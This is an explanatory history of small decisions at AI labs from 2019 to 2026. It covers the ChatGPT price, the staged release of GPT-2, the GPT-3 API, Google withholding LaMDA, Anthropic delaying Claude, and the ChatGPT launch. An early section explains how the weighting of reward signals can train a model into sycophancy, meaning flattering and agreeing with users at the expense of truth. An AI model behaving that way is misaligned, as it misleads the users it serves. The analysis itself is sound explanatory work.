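# Small decisions inside AI labs that changed how AI was deployed, 2019 to 2026

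## How to tell whether a small decision mattered

Deployment means a company making an AI model available to people outside the team that built it. Since 2019, a few companies have made most of the deployments that the public noticed, including OpenAI (the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. They are called frontier labs because they train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Some of their decisions, such as committing billions of dollars to computing power, looked large at the time. A small decision is one that a few people make quickly, sometimes in an afternoon, expecting little to come of it. The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, after a short sprint.

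It is much harder to show that a small decision changed the course of AI than to claim it afterwards. A good place to start is how a model reaches the public, because that process determines where a few people can change the result.

### From training run to public release

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. Research leaders and the executives who allocate computing power usually decide what to train and how big to make it. Training costs so much that this is seldom a small decision. It produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant.

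Post-training turns the base model into something people can talk to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full outline of the process. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, some written by people and some by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Each source of ratings is a reward signal. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. The staff who run post-training choose the signals and how much each one counts.

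That last choice, how much weight to give each signal, can change which answer a model is trained to prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blunt, accurate answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering, less accurate one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The result switches when the weight on correctness falls below 62.5%. In this example, changing one setting produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests, without anyone having decided to build a flattering model.

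Research staff then run the model through fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced employees also spend time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety staff look for dangerous behaviour, and for the most capable models they also check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For a big launch, the lab publishes the safety results in a system card. OpenAI wrote that, as of May 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while tests for things like deception served more to track progress. Its formal process could therefore allow a launch despite a worrying result on a test for deception.

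If the model passes, product staff usually run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Typically, a group of product and research managers then approves a routine update, while top executives approve a major model. Boards can also be involved. OpenAI's nonprofit board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees model releases. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release, but that power may or may not work under pressure.

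Many small decisions come after a model is approved, and people make them late and quickly. The company can publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter the model. It can instead keep the weights and offer the model through a chat app or sell access through an API, a controlled connection for outside software. It can also stage the release, starting with smaller or more restricted versions and watching for harm. Someone sets a price, and product staff pick the default model, the one users get without choosing. Product or research staff write the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

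The outline above dates from 2025, and the checks have since spread to earlier stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, provides for risk assessment during development and both before and after release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, treats use by the company's own staff as a separate stage between research and public release. So "the launch decision" covers less in the early cases than in the late ones.

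### Three tests for a case

The first test is whether the decision was small when people made it, regardless of how famous it became. This depends on how many people took part, how long they spent and what they expected. The best evidence includes forecasts, budgets and labels such as "pilot". Hindsight can distort the judgment, since outsiders tend to read a grand plan into a rushed choice and insiders enjoy emphasizing how casual it was.

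Second, the company must have had a real alternative. Someone should have proposed it, drafted it or argued for it at the time, and the company should have been able to carry it out. If money, law or a rival's move left only one workable course, the people who chose it mattered less than the pressure on them.

The third test is the hardest: the later effect must be traceable to the decision. That means following the links one by one and asking at each whether something else would have produced the same result. It requires a counterfactual, a judgement of what would probably have happened had the decision gone the other way. In symbols, let *p* be the chance of the outcome given the decision and *q* its chance given the alternative. The decision's effect on the odds is *p* − *q*. If a rival would have done the same thing anyway with probability 0.9, then *q* is at least 0.9 and the decision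 added at most 0.1, however neat the story. Nobody can measure these numbers for a single historical event. Writing them down is still useful, because most popular accounts report *p* and forget *q*. (They also tend to cover only the decisions that became famous, which makes small decisions in general look mightier than they are.)

A decision can affect timing, form or final outcome. If it changes only the timing, a product might arrive six months sooner with little else different. If it changes the form, the same kind of product arrives with a different interface, payment scheme or set of habits around it. A change in final outcome affects things such as which company leads or whether people come to harm. Contingency is the degree to which a result depended on particular choices, and a case can show a lot of it in timing and hardly any in outcome. Early events sometimes limit what can happen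 later or make some results more likely, which is called path dependence. A change in form can affect the outcome in this way, but a claim that it did needs evidence.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Much of what the public knows about decisions inside AI labs comes from people with a stake in how the story is told, so it helps to rank sources roughly by reliability.

Sworn testimony and court exhibits come first. A witness under oath can be punished for lying, and an exhibit such as an email shows what somebody wrote before anyone knew how things would turn out. But lawyers choose exhibits that help their side and ask only about what matters to the lawsuit, so a genuine message can appear without the messages around it. Witnesses also forget, and sometimes claim to forget when it suits them.

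A company's own account of a failure comes next. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, so its admissions deserve more trust than its boasts. OpenAI's statement that launching a 2025 update had been "the wrong call" is good evidence that it overruled a warning. The weakness of such accounts is what they leave vague. OpenAI published this one a week after the update, called its diagnosis an early assessment, gave no figures for the A/B test and used "we" for whoever made the decision. Companies also tend to describe a failure as a gap in procedure, because they can then announce a fix in the same account.

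Reporting from documents or many interviews ranks third. A good reporter can find what a company would never publish and can check one person's account against another's. But anonymous sources often have a grievance or a job to protect, and five of them may all be repeating one colleague's version. Readers usually can't tell when either is true. Such reporting is therefore more reliable about what happened than about why.

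Later recollections by people with a stake in the story rank last. They have some value because these people were there and are often the only source on what somebody was thinking. But they also compress months into a single scene, get dates wrong and leave out colleagues who disagreed. A self-deprecating story is no more reliable than a boastful one, because "we had no idea what we were doing" flatters anyone whose product then succeeded.

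The order is only a starting point. A plain document from the time can correct a confident memory, even if no court has seen it, and an insider's recollection is much more credible when such a document supports it.

### A worked example: the $20 price

ChatGPT launched as a free product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later recalled that by December 2022 the company had no business model for it and could not go on that way. OpenAI announced a $20-a-month subscription on 1 February 2023 (*Introducing ChatGPT Plus*, 2023).

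Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT at OpenAI, described how the company set the subscription price on Lenny's Podcast in August 2025. Heavy demand kept taking the service offline, and the subscription was at first a way to turn away less serious users. Turley called a pricing expert but ran out of time to use most of the advice. He posted a Google Form on Discord, a chat platform, with four standard questions found through a web search.

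OpenAI's *Waitlist for professional ChatGPT access*, a form that survives, asks at what monthly price the respondent would find ChatGPT too expensive to consider, so cheap that its quality seemed doubtful, expensive but still possible, and a bargain. The Dutch economist Peter van Westendorp introduced this method in 1976. An analyst plots the share of people who call each price too cheap and the share who call it too expensive, and usually takes the price at which these shares are equal as the best one. The other two questions help to define an acceptable range. The method is quick, but it records what people say they would pay, and these respondents were enthusiasts who had chosen to fill in a waitlist form.

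Charging at all was not a small decision, since the company needed the money, but choosing the price was. Altman said the choice involved no rigorous pricing study, in an interview relayed by *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The launch announcement is consistent with his account, since OpenAI called the plan a pilot and said it was already exploring cheaper ones. Outsiders thought the choice was more deliberate. Turley recalled that the morning after the form went out, a press article praised the team's "genius" questions.

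Another price was also possible, and the evidence for it is stronger than recollection. On 23 January 2023, nine days before the launch, Fortune (2023) reported a fee of $42 a month. Synthedia's *OpenAI Briefly Revealed Pricing for ChatGPT Pro and Then Removed It* recorded that the company had shown the price and then taken it down.

These records also show how people misremember. Turley remembered a debate over something "slightly higher" than $20, but $42 is more than double. Altman remembered a test of two prices, $20 and $42, probably in late December or early January, yet $42 was still in the news in late January. The form doesn't include a price. Most likely, the survey came first, then OpenAI tried $42 on some users, and it settled on $20 close to the launch. If so, the popular story that a Google Form produced the price leaves out the $42 test.

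The third test gives a more mixed result. The page for *Inside ChatGPT*, podcast host Rachitsky's interview with Turley, calls $20 the price that "everyone copied". The dates fit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Pro* (2023) set the same $20 price seven months after ChatGPT Plus, and Google followed in February 2024 at $19.99. But the word "copied" comes from Turley and Rachitsky, and neither can say why Anthropic or Google chose its price. Google may instead have chosen $19.99 as the next step up its own price list, since its plan included the two terabytes of storage that it already sold for $9.99, as Android Authority's *Gemini Advanced is here, and you better prepare your wallet for it* (2024) noted. Round numbers near $20 are also common for subscriptions. Copying is still the best single explanation for the price Anthropic chose, because it was a direct rival selling a very similar product,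 and it is a plausible explanation for Google's.

The choice of $20 barely affected timing, because some paid plan was coming within weeks at whatever price, but it seems to have had a lasting effect on the form paid plans took. By 2026 OpenAI had added plans at $8, $100 and $200, according to VentureBeat, but Plus still cost $20, as did Anthropic's Claude Pro. Once buyers have learned what an AI subscription costs, a company that charges twice as much has to justify the difference, which is a mild form of path dependence.

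Turley's own doubt is about the final outcome. He has wondered aloud whether the low price, once others had copied it, wiped out a good deal of market value, though he added that wider access mattered more. The answer depends on how many more people subscribed at $20 than would have at $42. At $20, OpenAI needs 2.1 times as many subscribers to take in the same revenue. If each subscriber costs $10 a month to serve, the margins are $10 and $32, and it needs 3.2 times as many to make the same profit. Whether $20 drew that many extra people is unknown, because nobody can observe how many would have subscribed in 2023 at $42.

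The level of the fee may also matter less than the fact that it was flat. Altman personally chose $200 for the later Pro plan and expected it to make money. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in January 2025 Altman said the plan was losing money because people used it more than the company had expected. With a flat fee at any price, the seller risks customers using more than the fee covers. According to Digital Today, Turley said in March 2026 that OpenAI had "stumbled into" subscriptions and that its pricing was bound to change dramatically.

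## 2019 to mid-2022: models that were held back

Until 2019, AI researchers who trained a language model usually published a paper and put the code and weights online, so that others could check the results and build on them. In the years before ChatGPT, OpenAI held back GPT-2 and GPT-3, Google held back the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, and Anthropic held back the first Claude. Each time, the people in charge gave safety as a reason, and outsiders suspected another one. The companies mostly gained time, and how much depended on how hard the model was to copy.

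### GPT-2: nine months in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it on 40 gigabytes of internet text, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model's weights. Given a few opening lines, GPT-2 could continue for several paragraphs and stay mostly on the subject, which was new. OpenAI's main example was a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which included an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. The company published a paper, part of the code and the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. It held back the larger versions because it said people could use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk.

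*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of the decision, drawing on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. The OpenAI staff in it mostly appear under pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior employee, described a long stretch in 2018 when employees played with the model and showed each other what it wrote. Some told Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted the results on the company's Slack, where they alarmed people. There was little systematic evidence. Two months after the announcement, a colleague on the policy team pointed out that they were far from having enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions.

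OpenAI had motives besides preventing misuse. Cameron also called the decision symbolic, arguing that labs would one day have to withhold dangerous models if progress continued, and that somebody should practise while the stakes were low. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post on a related model and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that others would soon publish similar systems in the normal way, and that OpenAI should set the terms of the discussion first.

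OpenAI could have published all of GPT-2, as the field expected. It also considered relying on licence terms, but it could not have enforced them around the world. In its February 2019 announcement, the company promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It did not call the strategy a staged release until May, when it put out a version with 355 million parameters. It released a version with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. By then, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, described staged release as the process the company had chosen in February.

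### How long the delay lasted

Other people could build the same model, and several did. OpenAI's methods were not new, and its data came from public web pages. The main obstacle was the cost of computing power, which Shevlane estimated at roughly $25,000 to $50,000.

In late May, three and a half months after the announcement, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a similar model built to write fake news. They had started work on it in April. They did not post the largest version online, but they emailed it to researchers who asked, after little more than a web search of each person's name. They also published the training code.

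In June an undergraduate in Germany, Connor Leahy, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent some 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google gave him free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him and explained the misuse risks in more detail, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. What turned him was a second call, with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. This researcher thought that the model itself would do little harm. The argument was about habits: a lab that says it needs time before releasing something should get that time, because one day it may matter. Leahy kept his model private. (It also turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.)

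On 20 August OpenAI wrote in its six-month follow-up that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University released one. Salesforce followed in September with a slightly larger model whose output users could steer more easily. Shevlane estimates that the staged release kept malicious people from getting a model comparable to the full GPT-2 for about four to seven months.

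The Grover team, Leahy, the Brown students and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud service. Google gave away much of that computing power because, one of the Brown students told Shevlane, it wanted people to write papers using its own chips. For a while, those chips were the easiest way to train such models. The cloud team asked the students to release their model quietly. Nvidia, a rival chipmaker, published code that made it easy to train even bigger models on its hardware, but didn't release the weights of its own. Competition between the two chip suppliers, neither of which opposed OpenAI's policy, therefore helped to shorten the delay.

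OpenAI has explained the final release in more than one way. *GPT-2 1.5B release* noted that larger models had come out since August but said OpenAI was continuing with its original plan. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. All three explanations may be true, though Cameron's admission deserves the most trust.

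### Did withholding GPT-2 help?

Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the delays were meant to give researchers time to reduce the risk of misuse and the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read. OpenAI and four university partners studied the model during those months. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it, or trained it further on chosen texts, to produce propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from The New York Times, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Cornell also asked people to score the credibility of text from different versions out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07. The full model, which OpenAI held back until November, scored 6.91, barely more than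 the 6.72 for the 774-million version that anybody could download from August.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This could mean that the danger was imaginary or that withholding the model worked, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. But by November, comparable models had been free to download for over two months with no visible wave of abuse, which makes it more likely that GPT-2 was fairly harmless.

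Many machine learning researchers objected from the start. They thought OpenAI was seeking publicity for an ordinary advance, and they resented that journalists got to try the model before scientists did. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that researchers were often hostile, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt even if they doubted that this model was especially risky.

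The more serious complaint was that withholding models slowed down defences. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers who could not study a strong generator would have no defence when somebody hostile built one. His team had asked OpenAI for access, but OpenAI offered only a smaller version, through a demo that gave them no control over how it chose words. A language model gives a probability for every possible next word, and separate software then picks one. OpenAI's software picked only from the most likely words, which makes text unusually predictable and therefore easier to detect. A propagandist with the model's weights would choose words differently. Zellers's team wanted to test against that harder case, so they built Grover and then adapted it to recognise machine-written articles.

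OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of text from the full GPT-2, but the company thought a working system would need 99.9% or better. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, so about five out of six flagged posts are real. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 real ones. Giving researchers access sooner might have improved detectors somewhat, but it would hardly have closed that gap in nine months, and website owners would still have had to install the detectors and deal with complaints. Shevlane is sceptical for a broader reason, arguing that handing out machine guns along with bulletproof vests does not make people safer.

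Zellers was still right about the consequences of shutting researchers out. The Brown students, too, had at first only wanted to study GPT-2, and they built their own copy after failing to get access. By not giving a few academics access, OpenAI prompted some of the replications that cut short its delay in releasing the model.

The effect on other companies lasted longer. Hugging Face, a start-up that otherwise published its work freely, said in May 2019 that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs in Israel also followed OpenAI's schedule, though it said it thought the fake-news risk was overblown. Nvidia, Microsoft, Facebook and Google each withheld a model or piece of code over the following year. Fear of bad press was part of the reason, and Cameron said openly that OpenAI had meant to change what the press would ask about. Universities, where nobody could order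 a researcher not to publish, were less affected.

None of this became a rule. Oren Etzioni, head of the institute that co-produced Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, before publishing its model. Shevlane found that a few of the non-profit's staff had supplied a list of questions, which Salesforce answered privately. In 2019 OpenAI itself decided who got early access during its staged release. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) proposed that a neutral board make such decisions, so that testers would not lose access for reporting unflattering results.

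### GPT-3: access without the weights

OpenAI's next model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Training it took an estimated 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, compared with 2.5 × 10²¹ for GPT-2. A user could show it two or three examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and it would continue the pattern without further training. OpenAI delayed the paper by some months and published it in May 2020 without a blog post. Cameron told Shevlane that the team deliberately released "just a really big, dull paper".

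The small decision that mattered most began as a convenience. Around January 2020, some researchers set up an internal service that let colleagues send text to the model and get text back, because they learned more about the model as more people tried it. By Cameron's account, the service was probably not meant as a product, but someone noticed pretty quickly that it might be good enough to sell. On 11 June, about five months after the service was set up, OpenAI opened it to selected outsiders as its first commercial product. Other companies later took up the same business model.

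OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access through an API instead of publishing the weights. The income would pay for research. Few organisations could have run such a large model themselves, so an API would let more of them use it. And the company could respond to misuse, which it cannot do once the weights are published. Every API request passed through OpenAI's computers, so it could read what customers were doing, review each application before it went live, insist that a person check the output and cut off anyone who used the model for spam or harassment.

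The safety argument has held up fairly well. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to detect and shut out government-backed hackers who were using its later models. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI would never have seen them. But money mattered too, both from customers and from Microsoft, which had agreed in 2019 to invest $1 billion. In the interview transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann, who worked on GPT-3 and later co-founded Anthropic, says he made demos to help raise a billion dollars from Microsoft and helped move GPT-3 onto its systems. Cameron mentioned wanting to show Microsoft that OpenAI could earn something. OpenAI (2020) announced in September that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

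Both motives favored an API, so that choice is weak evidence of which mattered more. Publicity is a better test because the motives conflicted over it. The people who had kept the paper dull wanted to avoid a rush by other labs to build bigger models, but a product needs customers who have heard of it. In July 2020, early users began posting demonstrations, especially of GPT-3 writing working software. Worldwide searches for its name rose sharply, nearly two months after the paper had appeared to little notice. The commercial motive prevailed on publicity, though possibly without anyone deciding that it should.

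Some people still wanted the weights to be public, including Leahy, who had changed his mind again. He thought GPT-3 might be an early form of something dangerous, and that researchers without rich employers needed to take it apart to learn how it worked. He and a group of volunteers called EleutherAI set out to build an open equivalent. GPT-2 had been, in his words, a matter of "plug the parts together". But a model of GPT-3's size did not fit on one chip, so engineers had to split it across many machines, and Google's free computing power was no longer enough. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up on building a full-size model. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered its chips in return for help testing them, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed deliveries. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in the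 summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022, which was still only about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

Richer organisations released models of GPT-3's size. In May 2022 Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B to researchers who applied for them, and in July an international collaboration called BigScience published BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, for anyone to download. BLOOM came out 26 months after the GPT-3 paper, while the equivalent gap for GPT-2 was six months. Cameron had expected the lead to last "a year, at best". It lasted longer mostly because GPT-3 cost more to train, as its methods were no more secret than GPT-2's.

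OpenAI's rivals would probably have sold their models through APIs anyway. Companies already sold other software that way, and an API was an obvious choice for a model too big for customers to run themselves. But the details of OpenAI's arrangement did spread by copying, and the evidence of copying is better than it is for the $20 subscription. AI21 and the Canadian company Cohere both launched paid access with rules of use very like OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that in AI21's terms, the company's own name repeatedly linked to OpenAI's charter.

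### Meena and LaMDA: Google says no

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer then working on YouTube, started a chatbot as a side project around 2018. Google described it in a research paper in January 2020 under the name Meena. It had 2.6 billion parameters, more than GPT-2, and was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation.

*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Fox Business report, describes how Google held back its chatbot Meena. The team wanted to release it, if only in the limited way that OpenAI had released GPT-2. Leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet Google's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer design that underlies nearly all modern language models, joined the project, and with more data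 and computing power Meena became LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access, build LaMDA into the Google Assistant and put up a public demo. The Assistant team ran experiments, but Google did not put up the demo. At its annual conference in May 2021, it instead showed two prerecorded conversations, with LaMDA playing the dwarf planet Pluto in one and a paper airplane in the other.

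A blog post from the time supports the official reason. In the post, which introduced Meena and is quoted by Shevlane, the model's makers wrote that they were not releasing a demo because of safety and bias challenges, but that they might share the model in the coming months. The worry was reasonable. Microsoft had launched a chatbot called Tay in 2016 and withdrawn it after users got it to praise Hitler. People who tried tools built on LaMDA told Fox Business that some of the tools had recommended restaurants that did not exist.

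Current and former employees gave the same reporters another explanation, which was that executives feared harming Google's reputation and its search advertising business, the source of most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. By then, the executives had been through years of public disputes about AI. During one in late 2020, the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google denies it.

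Concern for reputation explains Google's refusals better than fear for search revenue does. Fear for revenue would account for keeping a chatbot away from the public, since people who ask a chatbot may not click on advertisements. It explains less well why Google also refused a small trial or access for outside researchers, who threatened no revenue, or why it tested LaMDA in its Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. Concern for reputation fits all of the refusals, but it is hard to separate from concern for safety, because a chatbot that insults people harms both them and the company that runs it. An executive could cite the AI principles sincerely while also worrying about bad press.

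Google's later actions suggest that its standard was flexible. In February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT appeared, it announced a chatbot called Bard, based partly on the same technology. It told reporters that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement around, it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA had improved in the meantime, by the company's own measures. But Google's urgency to release an imperfect product fits poorly with the idea that the model had just passed a fixed safety test. More likely, Google accepted more risk once a rival's release meant that waiting would put it at a disadvantage.

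Google's refusal to release LaMDA was not absolute, even before ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, says the company considered releasing a version in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused internal controversy. He had an obvious interest in that account. Google did announce an app called AI Test Kitchen in May, and from August it let small groups try LaMDA in a few narrow exercises.

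De Freitas and Shazeer had already left Google in late 2021. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, had personally asked them to stay but had not promised a public release. They incorporated Character Technologies that November and in 2022 launched Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots playing Socrates or a psychologist. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Google still had the weights, but the people who knew how to make them were gone. In August 2024 it licensed Character's technology and hired both men back, and Shazeer became one of the technical leads of Gemini, its main family of models. On this evidence, Google's caution delayed a public chatbot from these two engineers by perhaps two years and led them to release it at another company.

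### The first Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, faced a similar choice, but it was a small company with no search business to protect and no long history of public controversies. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and prioritized using it for safety research over deploying it publicly. TIME magazine has put the date in the summer. The two dates may refer to different stages, since a model can need months of work after its first training run before it is ready for the public.

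Anthropic's reasons for holding Claude back have shifted in emphasis. In a statement on 8 March 2023, days before Claude went on sale, the company said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating them, and was deploying Claude now that the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave a more dramatic account on an Indian podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic held the model back for fear that it would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, and felt free to join once someone else had started the race. He said the world "probably" gained a few months and Anthropic probably gave up the lead among consumers.

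The two accounts are consistent, and the earlier one also includes a warning that competition could push companies to deploy untrustworthy AI. But both date from after ChatGPT's success, which made having held back a rival product a much better story.

Amodei's "few months" is a plausible upper limit. The gap before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 was five months if Claude was ready for the public in June, and less than three if it was ready in September. Part of that gain may have been lost, since a rumour about Claude reportedly hastened ChatGPT's launch. The claim about the consumer lead is weaker because it depends on an unknown company's chatbot catching on in 2022 as ChatGPT did, and on Anthropic offering it in a form that ordinary people could use. When Claude launched in March 2023, it was mainly for businesses and developers, and Anthropic opened its chat website to the public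 only in July. That choice must also have lost it consumers.

Sceptics doubt Anthropic's motive, and their general charge, which the interviewer put to Mann in 2025, is that the company talks about danger to stand out and raise money. Mann replied that a company seeking attention would behave differently. He cited a later case in which Anthropic had a prototype that could operate a consumer's computer, could not make it safe enough, and released the capability only to developers. That shows some willingness to forgo a product, though when the company was much richer than in 2022. It is also an insider's account, and it does not establish whether the first Claude was a finished product that Anthropic sacrificed or a promising model that it was not yet equipped to sell.

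There is also a dispute about what Anthropic had promised. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field to keep its research relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter asked how this was consistent with releasing Claude while it was apparently still ahead of what the public could use, and suggested that perhaps it was ahead of public models but not of other labs' private ones. This fits Amodei's account that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were. The lead was short in any case, since OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day Claude went on sale.

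Others who spoke to Anthropic's leaders in those years came away believing the company had a firmer policy of releasing only models that were second best. Some employees have since replied that this described the company's priorities at the time and was never a commitment. The wording of the 2023 statement supports the employees. In it, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research and announced plans for binding commitments tied to safety standards, but it did not pledge to stay behind. The statement does not settle what people heard in private conversations, which an investor or a recruit could reasonably have relied on. Mann remembers the founders wanting an organisation that could be "on the frontier" while putting safety first, and says that Anthropic was "finally" there with Claude 3 Opus, which it released in March 2024.

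## November 2022: the two-week launch of ChatGPT

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was nearly ready after months of testing. The company planned to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for people to try it with. Kevin Roose of The New York Times learned of the plan from three people who knew the company's inner workings, and *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints his column. In mid-November, an executive told staff that the company would first release a free chatbot, running on an older model, in two weeks. They finished the chatbot, ChatGPT, in thirteen days.

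### A chatbot that OpenAI had shelved

The chatbot had existed inside OpenAI for most of a year before its release. Staff interviewed for The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traced it to WebGPT, a December 2021 tool that searched the internet and wrote answers in a conversational window. The team gave GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, a similar interface. OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's 2022 developer conference, but it drew almost no attention.

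Testers were lukewarm about the chatbot. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that testers did not know what to talk to it about. The team also shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and Nick Turley emailed each of them daily to ask how it was going. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, recalled that about 10% of the group, or about five people, used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Although the team later took these habits as a sign that people would keep using the chatbot, OpenAI put it aside and tried to build expert versions for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report from February 2023 that dates this work to autumn 2022 and adds that the expert versions had not caught on even inside the company.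 Brockman described going back to the general chatbot as almost a Hail Mary, a last desperate attempt.

In November 2022, OpenAI could have waited for GPT-4, as some staff wanted. It could also have spent longer polishing what it had, or narrowed the product to help with meetings, writing or coding. The team discussed narrowing it, but John Schulman, a co-founder, opposed the idea. Reuters reported in June 2026, in a story that Daily Sabah carried, that other employees were building a "super-assistant" while Schulman worked separately on a chat interface, and that officials had at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4.

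On Thursday 17 November, thirteen days before the launch, much of the system already existed, according to Christina Kim, another researcher on the project, but nobody had tested it for security weaknesses. The team cancelled its plans for Thanksgiving, which fell on the 24th, and spent much of the two weeks trying to make the model misbehave. Around the 29th they changed the product's name. That night the company was still debating whether to launch. On Wednesday 30 November it launched ChatGPT with a blog post, and Sam Altman tweeted a link.

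### Why OpenAI stopped waiting

Roose's sources gave two reasons. Some executives feared that a rival would upstage GPT-4 by releasing a chatbot first. They also thought that releasing an old model to the public would get them feedback for improving the new one.

Reuters identified the rival as Anthropic, citing four people who said that rumours about its chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November and that Altman responded by telling staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible. The journalist Karen Hao, in her history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, also says the rumour triggered the launch, but she describes it as false because Anthropic was not about to launch anything. The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic did have a chatbot, the first Claude, but did not put it on sale until March 2023. OpenAI therefore had more time than the few weeks it thought it had.

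People who have spoken on the record for OpenAI say much less about rivals. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it was introducing ChatGPT to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman and Altman both thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. On OpenAI's own podcast (OpenAI, 2025), Turley mentioned the approaching holidays as a natural deadline and said he was glad the team had not taken two more weeks to train a better model.

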